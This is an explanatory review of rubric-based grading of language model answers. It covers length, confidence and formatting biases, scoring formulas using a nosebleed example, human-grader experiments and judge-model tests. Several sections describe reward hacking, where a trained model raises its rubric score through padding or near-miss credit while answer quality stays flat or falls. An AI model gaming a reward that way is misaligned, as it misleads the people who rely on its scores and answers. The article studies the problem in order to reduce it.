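# Rubric-based grading of language model outputs and its residual biases

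## How a rubric grades an answer and where a bias can remain

A rubric is a list of criteria, written before grading begins, that a grader applies to every answer. Teachers use rubrics for essays and examinations. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them to measure how good a model's answers are, and since 2024 developers have also trained models on the resulting scores. Rubrics matter most where no program can check the answer. A computer can confirm a sum or test code, but a person or another model has to judge advice about a nosebleed. Graders tend to give higher marks to answers that are long, smooth, confident or neatly laid out, even when these features add nothing. A fixed list of specific demands might reduce this bias, or it might move the bias to a part of the process that fewer people inspect.

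### Ways of grading an answer

Human raters may be members of the public, whom a company pays by the task, or specialists such as physicians. Either way they are slow and expensive, so much of the work has passed to judge models: language models that receive a question, an answer and some instructions, and return a grade. (Papers also call them verifiers, autograders or "LLM-as-a-judge".)

Both kinds of grader can work holistically, giving one overall score or preference without a list of criteria. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a typical instruction for a judge model: rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The judge model must decide what each of those words requires for each answer. Such grades are inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a test of 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts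 and their responses. When a judge model rated the same answer ten times, one in five ratings, and often more, differed from its most frequent score.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two answers. This requires no scale, but it makes ties rare. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave judge models pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. Depending on the model, the judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of the comparisons. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, they gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When a grader picks a winner between equally good answers, style can determine the choice. In a second test, on open-ended questions, the researchers rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the pairwise preferences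 and about 9% of those based on separate scores. Neither method in that test used a weighted list of criteria. A study that replaces pairwise comparison with a rubric both introduces criteria and scores each answer separately, so the criteria may account for only part of any improvement.

A grader using a rubric gives a verdict on each criterion, normally "met" or "not met", and a score is calculated from the verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a software toolkit for this kind of grading that also allows criteria with ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, or unordered categories. The toolkit sends each criterion to the judge model in a separate request, because a model that sees several at once may let its impression of one affect its verdict on the next.

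### Four effects, and what training does with them

Tripathi and colleagues give a general definition of this kind of bias. Suppose a grader is instructed to assess a quality p of an answer y to a question x. Adding a feature f, such as an assertive tone, without changing p produces a new answer y_f. If the grade R changes, so that R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), the grader has responded to f. Length, fluency, confidence and style effects all have this form.

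Suppose someone asks how to stop a nosebleed, and the right advice is to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose for ten to fifteen minutes.

- A length effect: one answer gives this advice once, another gives it and then repeats it in a closing paragraph, and the second scores higher.
- A fluency effect: "Lean forward, soft part of nose you pinch, fifteen minutes" loses marks to a smooth sentence with the same content.
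- A confidence effect: "I am sure you should lean forward" beats "I think you should lean forward".
- A style effect: a bulleted list under a bold heading beats the same words in a plain paragraph.

A rubric needs to define fluency carefully, since people easily confuse it with correctness or polish. Under the instructions for a judge model in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), a false sentence can be perfectly fluent, and neither a casual tone nor a well-formed list counts as a defect of fluency.

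Human readers show two of these effects. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. Estimates rose when the explanation began with "I am sure", and rose again when it was longer. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence. People's estimates became more accurate when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability of being right. A grader who responds to confidence is therefore mistaken only when the tone doesn't match the likelihood that the answer is correct.

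Training amplifies small effects of this kind. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop. The model being trained writes 16 answers to a question, and a judge model grades each one. The training algorithm compares the grades within the group, then makes answers with above-average grades more likely and the rest less likely. A grade used this way is called a reward, and a rubric score used this way is called a rubric reward. Because only the differences between grades affect training, a judge model that gave every answer a tenth too much would do no harm, but one that gave a tenth too much only to the longer answers would push the model towards length at every update. When the reward rises while the quality of the answers stays the same or falls, researchers call this reward hacking.

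### Why the criteria come first

In holistic grading, the grader decides what a good answer needs while reading one. For example, a polished answer that describes the blood vessels of the nose in detail can make the grader think the question called for anatomy, so that an answer without it seems incomplete. If the criteria and their weights are set beforehand, a persuasive answer cannot change them, though it may still receive a verdict it does not deserve.

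In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) fixed the items, criteria, weights and grading procedure of their medical benchmark on 1 May 2026, before they evaluated any model. They set the weights by clinical importance and potential harm, independently of an answer's length or wording.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six judge configurations mark the same answers to 12 Taiwanese examination questions with less and less guidance. Removing the criteria and their levels but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well cut agreement among the judges from 0.888 to 0.628, on an index where 1 means that they are interchangeable, and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. These results support fixing a standard in advance, but they are weaker support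 for lists of criteria as such, since nearly all of the measured effect came from the official answer. Requests for advice rarely come with an official answer, however, so criteria may matter more there.

A list of criteria does not always fix how much each one counts. In the variant that did best in Gunjal and colleagues' tests, the judge model reads the criteria and their importance labels but returns a single score from 1 to 10. It weighs the criteria anew for each answer, so a persuasive answer regains some influence over the weights.

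### The score, and what added text does to it

A common form of the rubric score appears in the work of Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something a good answer has and negative for something it should not have. Then:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

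The result lies between 0 and 1. A rubric for the nosebleed question might have four criteria:

- weight 5: tells the person to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose
- weight 3: says when to get medical help
- weight 2: mentions that blood-thinning medicines can prolong the bleeding
- weight −4: tells the person to tilt the head back

The absolute weights add up to 14. A short answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the fourth earns 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, so it scores 12/14, or about 0.86. A longer answer that also mentions blood thinners scores 14/14, or 1. A third answer adds two paragraphs of padding to the longer one and advises blowing the nose hard as soon as the bleeding stops. That advice is wrong because it can restart the bleeding, but no criterion mentions it, so the answer still scores 1.

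Some papers use other formulas. Rao and Callison-Burch subtract the penalties from the points earned, divide by the sum of only the positive weights, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. *ExecRubrics* (2026) also divides by the total positive points.

| Answer | Score with absolute weights | Score with penalties subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0/10 = 0 |
| Short answer | 12/14 = 0.86 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
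| Longer answer | 14/14 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Longer answer, padding, unlisted error | 14/14 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Longer answer that also recommends tilting the head back | 10/14 = 0.71 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

For any one question, both formulas put the answers in the same order, except that the cut-off at 0 gives all answers with a negative sum the same score. This is because the numerator of the first formula equals the signed sum in the second plus a constant, the total of the negative weights (4 here). More importantly, both formulas add up the criteria as if they were independent, so enough small merits can outweigh a serious mistake. Zhao and colleagues avoid this for the worst cases by giving no points for an item on which a model commits a listed safety-critical error.

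Now suppose that every verdict is correct, and consider what happens when an answer grows. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as the advice to pinch the nose. Further text does not remove what is already there, so it can turn such a criterion from not met to met and never back again. An absence criterion requires the answer to be free of something, such as the advice to tilt the head back, and here further text can only do harm. For any addition,

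change in score = (weights of presence criteria newly met − absolute weights of absence criteria newly broken) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

Extra text lowers the score only when it includes something that an absence criterion penalizes. Text that matches no criterion leaves the score unchanged. In the example, let p be the chance that an extra sentence supplies the missing remark on blood thinners and q the chance that it recommends tilting the head back. The expected change in the score is (2p − 4q)/14, so the sentence raises the score on average whenever p is more than twice q. Other kinds of mistakes don't affect the calculation.

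An absence criterion can have a positive or a negative weight. Gunjal and colleagues word their "pitfall" criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give them a positive weight. The arithmetic is the same as for a negative criterion that the answer avoids. Some criteria require both the presence of one thing and the absence of another. "Recommends pinching as the first step" requires a recommendation and no later sentence that contradicts it, so added text can make an answer fail a criterion it had met.

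Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts, and found that presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Before training, the model they studied met 27.6% of the presence criteria and 51.6% of the absence criteria. These averages imply a lopsided incentive. By a rough calculation, text that met every remaining presence criterion would have added about 65 points out of 100, while text that broke every absence criterion the model still satisfied would have lost about 4.

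Including an absence criterion in a rubric also doesn't guarantee that a grader will enforce it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge model on 100 invented chatbot conversations, with response length as one of six criteria. The model recognised 70% of the answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long.

A link between length and score is easy to misread. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same clinical questions, and the score rose by 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. They point out that the instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their length. A detailed answer may meet more criteria because it contains more, and a grader is right to score it higher for that reason.

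### Four places where a bias can remain

A preference for length, fluency, confidence or style can remain in the criteria, the verdicts, the qualities no criterion covers, and the selection or training that uses the score.

Whoever writes a rubric has to choose, word and weight its criteria, and each step can introduce bias. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question, working from a reference answer. If a reference answer is long and covers a dozen topics, the rubric will probably cover them too, and a short answer that solves the person's problem will miss most of them. A grader can apply such a rubric without error and still favour length. Weights can have the same effect less noticeably. Raising the weight of the remark on blood thinners from 2 to 6 widens the gap between the short and the longer nosebleed answer from 0.14 to 0.33. Wording can also cause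 problems. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace much reward hacking to criteria that are ambiguous or have vague boundaries. A demand for "completeness", for example, encourages long answers with little content. The format of a rubric can add its own bias. On five-level scales, judge models favour certain levels because of their position in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the strength of this preference ranged from 0.15 for one model to 0.72 for another, with higher values meaning a stronger preference.

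A persuasive answer can still influence a judge model's verdicts on individual criteria. The nosebleed criterion with weight 5 has two parts, leaning forward and pinching, and a judge model may credit an answer that contains only one. Mahmoud and colleagues found this to be a common kind of undeserved credit, along with credit for content that the answer only implied and credit for staying on the general topic. A long, fluent answer would plausibly collect more of these near misses, though an error rate alone does not establish this. Such errors create a bias if they are more common in answers with a particular feature, such as length, and otherwise add noise. For example, if a judge model wrongly credited the remark on blood thinners in 5% of short answers and 20% of long ones, the long ones would gain an undeserved 0.02 on average over the short ones. Agreement with people is only a partial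 safeguard. Zhao and colleagues' automated grader agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as individual physicians did, but they caution that such agreement does not exclude biases that a judge model shares with the models it grades.

A rubric also misses any quality that no criterion covers, such as the advice to blow the nose hard. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a plausible reason for these gaps, which is that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it can be misleading, bloated, tangential or overconfident. If no criterion concerns tone and the verdicts are correct, sounding confident doesn't raise an answer's grade, but false certainty also goes unpenalized. A careful holistic grader might have marked down an answer that was sure of itself and wrong, whereas a rubric can do so only if someone listed that particular error.

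The last place a bias can remain is outside the grading, in how selection and training use the scores. Suppose a model mentions blood thinners in 20% of its short answers and 60% of its long ones, and is otherwise equally good in both styles. The long answers score 0.06 higher on average, and the difference is justified. But training favours answers that score above their group, so the long style becomes more common, and so does padding, because the score doesn't penalise it. Selection also magnifies grading errors. If a judge model wrongly credits answers that fail a criterion 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it credits at least one of 16 failing answers is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Selection then picks out that answer, or training reinforces it. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, as Shan and Shao describe, but this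 slows drift towards good answers as much as drift towards long ones.

### Telling a reduction from a relocation

The clearest evidence that a rubric reduces a bias would come from pairs of answers with the same substance, one of them longer, smoother or more assertive. The same graders would score each answer separately, once holistically and once with a rubric. A smaller gap between the paired answers under the rubric would show that it had reduced the bias's effect on the grade. The grades must also still distinguish good answers from bad ones, because a grader who gives everything the same mark shows no bias. Lin's experiment includes a check of this sort, in which blank answer sheets scored zero in all 432 gradings and official answers averaged 0.990. But the essays of six model configurations received nearly the same marks however much guidance the judges had, so the absence of a length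 effect among those essays would be very weak evidence that the judges had no length bias.

Correlations between score and length are a poor substitute for comparing matched answers. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human scores for a set of essays correlated with length at 0.71, and a judge model's scores at 0.39. The paper interprets this difference to mean that the model stuck more closely to the content of the rubric. That may be right, but better essays are often longer, so a grader that misses real merit can also have a lower correlation.

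Lin shows how misleading such a figure can be. Within a single question, the correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. But answers from one model family averaged about 230 characters and had a mean score of 0.875, while answers from the other averaged about 520 characters and had a mean score of 0.868. Lin concludes that longer answers to a given question score higher because they cover more of it, and that the judges do not reward length itself. Comparing the two families is a better test than the raw correlation, but it is not decisive, because the families differ in more than length and a reward for length could offset slightly weaker content in the longer answers.

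If a rubric only moved the preference for long answers elsewhere, matched answers would receive equal grades, but the preference would show up in criteria that list whatever long answers usually contain, in undeserved verdicts that cluster in long answers, or in a trained model that writes longer answers and makes more false claims as its score rises. To find it, researchers have to check the grading from outside. Mahmoud and colleagues use two comparisons to separate errors in the verdicts from flaws in the rubric. First, they keep the answers and the rubric the same and use stronger judge models, so that any difference comes from the verdicts. Then they ask strong judge models to compare answers with and without the rubric. If the judges prefer one answer with the rubric and the other without it, the rubric probably omits or overweights something.

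Judges without a rubric are subject to the same biases that rubrics are meant to remove, so their verdicts are stronger evidence when they go against those biases. For example, if judges who favor long answers choose the shorter of two, their preference for length cannot explain the choice, though it might if they choose the longer one.

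## Experiments with human graders

Psychologists studied how people grade with fixed criteria well before anyone graded language model outputs. Many of their experiments concern social bias, in which a grader responds to a candidate's sex, race or looks. Researchers can easily isolate this bias by changing only the name or photograph in a candidate's file.

### Choosing criteria before meeting the candidate

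In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants saw the same strengths in a man and a woman with the same file, but they changed which qualifications they thought the job required. For instance, they considered education more important when the educated applicant was a man. In another of the paper's experiments, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex. People who grade chatbot answers holistically can shift their criteria in the same way.

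The evidence behind this result is thin. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, pointed out that the original samples were small and described a much larger experiment that combined materials from the first police-chief study and a 2007 follow-up. This time male evaluators slightly preferred the woman, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria that people endorsed. Of the 194 researchers who forecast the result, 184 had predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have guessed the study's purpose, since those who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour women. The team did not repeat the commitment experiment, so its result still stands, but that experiment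 was small and tested a remedy for a bias that these materials no longer produce.

*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) offers firmer support from a different setting. Participants evaluated studies that compared day care with care at home. Before learning the results, some had to state whether they trusted random assignment or statistical matching more. According to Tierney and colleagues, participants who had made no commitment rejected a study's method when its result contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had committed, prior beliefs did not predict how they judged the evidence.

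Committing to criteria helps less when people have to invent them. For *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) invited researchers to submit remedies and tested 30 of them on more than 20,000 people. Each participant accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each applicant's file contained two grade averages, an interview score, a rating of the recommendation letters and a photograph. Half of the applicants were slightly better qualified than the rest, and each file was equally likely to show a more or a less attractive face. Without a remedy, people made the right decision about two-thirds of the time, and they held attractive applicants to a lower standard.

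The table shows results for the remedies that did best, combined from three of the four rounds and measured in standard deviations relative to people who received no help. Accuracy means the ability to tell better-qualified applicants from the others.

| Remedy | Reduction in attractiveness bias | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied rule: accept anyone who passes two of three cut-offs | 0.23 | 1.35 |
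| Supplied averages: accept anyone above average overall | 0.23 | 1.04 |
| Practice with feedback, no rule | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Participants write their own rule | 0.16 | 0.02 |

A rough conversion of the second-round figures shows that unaided participants accepted attractive applicants about 4 percentage points more often than other equally qualified applicants. The gap was under 1 point with the two-out-of-three rule. None of the seven remedies that mainly warned people about bias reduced the gap.

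A badly written rule also reduced the bias, but it made participants less accurate. It told them to accept applicants who passed two cut-offs, and to accept those who came "reasonably close" if they had a good average in the humanities. Roy and colleagues calculated that anyone who applied this rule consistently would have been right about 70% of the time. In the second round, participants who tried to apply it were right 64.5% of the time, against 67.8% for people without any rule. The rule was either too complicated or too vague. Its users treated attractive and unattractive applicants almost equally but made more mistakes about both, so the rule would have looked successful if the study had measured only the bias.

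The researchers had defined merit as the sum of four numbers, so a rule about those numbers was almost certain to address merit. This gave the good rules another advantage that few rubrics share, because no such formula exists for the quality of an essay or advice.

### One story, two names

An experiment on schoolteachers comes closer to grading an answer. David Quinn of the University of Southern California described it in *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021). He showed 1,549 American teachers one of two versions of a short handwritten story about a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade. The versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one, suggesting a Black author, and Connor in the other, suggesting a white one. Each teacher rated the story twice. The first scale had seven points, from far below to far above grade level,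 and had no explanation of what grade level meant. The second was a rubric with a single criterion, how well the writer recounts an event, and a description for each of its four levels.

On the vague scale, about 35% of teachers rated the white boy's story at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Black boy's, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. On the rubric, about 37% gave each version one of the top two levels. In exploratory analyses, the gap on the vague scale was larger among white teachers (about 8 points) and women (7 points). On the rubric, the gap was small and statistically insignificant in every group.

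If the two groups of teachers were about equal in size, each of these gaps has a margin of error of nearly 5 points in either direction. The gap on the vague scale is then barely distinguishable from zero, and there could still be a gap of several points under the rubric. The study's design could also explain some of the difference between the scales. Teachers always used the rubric second, and Quinn concedes that the different number of levels may have affected how much bias he could detect. The two scales also measured different things. A teacher who thought less of the Black boy's spelling could mark him down for it on the grade-level scale but not on the rubric. The rubric may therefore have made teachers fairer in judging the story, or it may have left out the qualities they judged unfairly. The boy's grade would be the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone who wants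 a rubric that covers everything of value.

### From names to length and tone

Part of this evidence also applies to biases toward length, fluency and confidence, because graders cannot change fixed criteria to favor a long answer any more than they can to favor a male applicant.

The other findings apply less well to language model outputs. A name or face is separate from the work, so a grader following a rule about interview scores can stop looking at the photograph. An organisation can also hide such cues. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) applied this method to political bias. But nobody can hide an answer's length or tone from its grader, who sees both again when checking each criterion.

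A brother's name also carries no information about a story's quality, so it should have no effect on the grade. Length and confidence can be related to quality, so a rubric that kept them from affecting the grade at all would also ignore some real merit.

A rubric's criteria can reward a feature that biases graders, such as length. The upper levels of Quinn's rubric call for "some detail" and a "well-elaborated" account, and a longer story is more likely to supply both. So the rubric could have widened the gap between short and long stories even as it closed a racial gap. This is a conjecture, since his experiment did not vary length, but it shows why a rubric's success against one bias does not predict its success against another.

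### Essays: halo, polish and length

Essay marking provides more direct evidence, because essays, like model outputs, vary in length and fluency. Splitting a mark into criteria helps only if markers can judge each criterion separately. The psychologist Edward Thorndike doubted that people can. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), he examined the ratings that army officers gave their men for intelligence, physique, leadership and character, and found that they were too closely correlated to be separate judgements. He called this the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences each specific rating.

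High correlations between criteria may reflect a halo, or people who organise an essay well may also argue well. Emily Lai, Edward Wolfe and Daisy Vickers (2015) separated the two possibilities in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*. Four groups of raters each scored the same student essays on a single criterion, a fifth group scored them on all the criteria, and a sixth gave holistic scores. If the correlations came only from the essays themselves, they should be the same whether one rater or several scored the criteria. The researchers found evidence of an additional halo when one rater scored everything. Even at best, the criteria captured only two distinguishable qualities.

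This result favours giving each criterion to a different person, or to a judge model in a separate request, as Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit does. However, each grader can still form an impression from the same smooth prose, and if they all like it, the bias affects every verdict.

Ali Reza Rezaei and Michael Lovorn tested whether polished writing sways graders in *Reliability and Validity of Rubrics for Assessment through Writing* (2010). They wrote two answers to a social-science question. One was polished but incomplete, and the other was complete but had many errors of spelling, grammar and sentence structure. Participants graded an answer once without a rubric and once with one. Polish influenced their marks more than content did, even with the rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn concluded that rubrics may not improve grading unless people learn how to design and use them. Participants who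 had already marked the answer may have stuck to their first impression, which would make the rubric look less useful than it is. But Quinn's teachers also rated the same text twice, and the gap in their ratings vanished. The results may differ because a teacher can judge how well a boy recounts his weekend without thinking about his brother's name, but has to read through bad grammar to find out whether an answer is complete.

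Much of the evidence on length is correlational. In 2005 Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined sample essays that the College Board had released for the new writing section of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Trained readers had scored them from 1 to 6 with a published guide that described each level. Perelman told the *New York Times* that length alone would have predicted the score more than 90% of the time. This correlation does not show that readers rewarded length itself, since able students write more in the time allowed. Perelman also found plain factual mistakes in high-scoring essays. These are more telling than the correlation, because they show trained readers faithfully applying a guide that told them not to penalise such mistakes.

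### The case for comparison

Some researchers on assessment would give up criteria altogether. In comparative judgement, many markers make pairwise comparisons of essays, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. In a common version, each essay has a value v, and the chance that a marker prefers essay A to essay B is

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

Two essays of equal value each win half the time, and an essay valued 2 units higher wins about 88% of the time. The software finds the values that best fit the recorded choices.

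Alastair Pollitt, in *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012), argues that people are better at comparing two things than at placing one on an absolute scale. A harsh marker and a lenient one can agree on which essay is better even if they would give each essay different marks. Royce Sadler, in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), objects to rubrics because an experienced marker may find a piece of work brilliant although it does not excel on the listed criteria, or mediocre although it does. Criteria also overlap, and some that matter become apparent only when the marker sees the work. On this view, a rubric increases agreement by limiting markers to the criteria someone managed to write down, but it reduces validity, the extent to which a mark measures what it is supposed to measure.

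Comparing essays in pairs is open to the same criticism. Suppose that every marker unknowingly adds a bonus b to the value of the longer essay. Two equally good essays should each win half the time, but with b = 0.5 the longer one wins 62% of the time. The model then places it half a unit higher, and nobody can detect the error from the data because the markers agree with one another. Tom Bramley (2015) found in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that the usual measure of reliability comes out too high when software uses earlier results to choose the pairs. Comparisons also leave no record of the markers' reasons, so a student whose essay loses has nothing specific to dispute.

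Sadler is right that a list of criteria cannot anticipate every merit, which supports keeping a holistic check alongside a rubric. But this is not evidence that comparing answers without a rubric reduces bias from length and style. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests of judge models, rewriting an answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering reversed far more preferences when the models compared answers in pairs than when they scored each answer separately. People may behave differently, but they also tend to prefer answers with headings, lists and bold type, as judge models do.

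### People grading AI answers

Developers have trained chatbots largely on comparisons of this kind, asking people which of two answers they prefer. In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added specific rules when it trained a chatbot called Sparrow. In *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements*, Amelia Glaese and colleagues describe 23 rules, most of which prohibited something, such as making threats or claiming to have a body. A rater received one rule, tried to trick the model into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. Other ratings recorded which answer people preferred, and the team trained Sparrow on both kinds of judgement. Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to trick it, about a third as often as a model without this training.

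People judged Sparrow's responses against one rule at a time, and this produced enough verdicts to train a model successfully. It is unknown whether these raters were less biased than holistic raters would have been, because no second group judged the same conversations holistically. The rules were also mostly absence criteria, which a response meets by leaving something out, while the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study consist mostly of presence criteria. Any bias toward long answers would have entered Sparrow's training mainly through raters' choices between responses.

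Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested the verdicts more directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They gave crowdworkers a list of possible faults, including factual errors, contradictions, repetition and irrelevance, and asked whether each was present in an answer. They also instructed the models to write more or less assertively, then compared the crowdworkers' verdicts with their own, more careful ones. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded assertive, even though they were answering yes-or-no questions about named faults. The researchers also found that overall quality scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The list therefore revealed errors that a single score tended to hide, but on a small scale the bias moved from the weighing of criteria to the verdicts. This is an early result, from models much weaker than today's.

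In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji created answers with deliberate flaws and found that raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. They then replaced the single overall judgement with separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This significantly improved a judge model's evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers.

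Both of these studies used general criteria. A rater deciding whether an answer "contains a factual error" has to know the facts or look them up. Otherwise, the rater has little to go on except how the answer sounds. A criterion written for one question requires less knowledge from the rater because its writer has already supplied it. For example, anyone who can read can decide whether an answer about a nosebleed tells the person to tilt the head back. Specific criteria should therefore make human graders less susceptible to confident, fluent writing than general ones do, though not completely, since even physicians who apply HealthBench's written criteria disagree on some verdicts.

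Researchers could test this with matched answers. To fix the weaknesses of Quinn's design, they could randomly assign each person to grade either holistically or with criteria written for the question, using scales with the same number of levels. Some of the answers should contain errors that the rubric lists and others errors that it omits, since a rubric that helps people catch listed errors may also make them less likely to penalise unlisted ones.

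## Controlled tests of judge models: changing the answer and changing the rubric

Judge models are easy to test with matched answers because they retain no memory of answers they graded earlier. Researchers can also keep the answer the same and change the rubric. Most of the judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the effect sizes may have changed.

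### Length and filler

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used two sets of answer pairs to test whether judge models prefer length itself or the content that often comes with it. For 50 pairs, a language model expanded a short answer from about 64 words to about 178, adding elaboration but no new facts. For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer from about 485 words to about 182, so the longer version was more complete. A judge that responds only to length will choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that ignores filler but notices missing content will choose it only in the second.

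The table shows each judge's preference for the longer answer in the expanded pairs, measured as the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge with no preference scores 0. For the last column, the judge compared each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

| Judge | Plain instructions | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, a rubric and both orders |
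|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

With plain instructions, every judge chose the complete answer over the cut one in at least 88% of pairs, so all five could recognise missing content. Three of them also tended to prefer the longer answer when it added nothing. With only 50 pairs, scores within about 0.25 of zero could be due to chance, and the scores of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and, narrowly, Gemini 2.5 Flash fall in that range. The test is also flawed because the "expanded" version was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored these pairs by their actual lengths, but a judge that chose the longer answer in one of them was choosing the original rather than the padded version.

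Soumik compared nine sets of instructions, including the plain ones and a rubric on its own. With the rubric, the judge gave scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then named a winner. Soumik checked the verdicts against 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people have judged in pairs. The rubric changed the judges' agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

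Combining reasoning, a rubric and both answer orders did best. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama, but it also moved four of the five judges towards longer answers. A judge can evidently agree more with people while becoming more biased towards length, perhaps because the people who compared the MT-Bench answers favoured length too. The rubric's criteria for completeness and depth may have encouraged the judges to value elaboration, though reasoning without a rubric moved GPT-4o almost as far. Ties probably account for some of the gain in agreement. People called 24% of the comparisons ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 4% of cases with plain instructions and 16% with the combination.

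The combination was less useful on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Llama's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 58.5% with the rubric alone and to 53.5% with the combination. Step-by-step reasoning without a rubric raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, also found that reasoning helps when one answer is worse. They had a model pad the worse answer in each pair, and a small judge's verdicts remained 74% consistent without reasoning and 83% consistent with it. In Soumik's expanded pairs, by contrast, neither answer had an advantage in content. Reasoning may help a judge find a real difference, but when there is none, it may also help the judge justify preferring the longer answer.

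### Formatting

Soumik's judges responded more strongly to formatting than to length. Each judge saw 50 pairs, in both orders, with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

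Readers may like headings and lists too, which would make the judges' preference reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use.

| Who chose | Share of choices for markdown |
|---|---|
| Two human annotators, combined | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

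One human annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%; the two, Soumik and a volunteer, agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Llama's 73% understates its preference for markdown, because it rated most of the remaining pairs as ties and chose prose in just 3%. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, and one of the two annotators had designed the study. Even so, the gap between people and the Gemini models is too wide for sampling error to explain.

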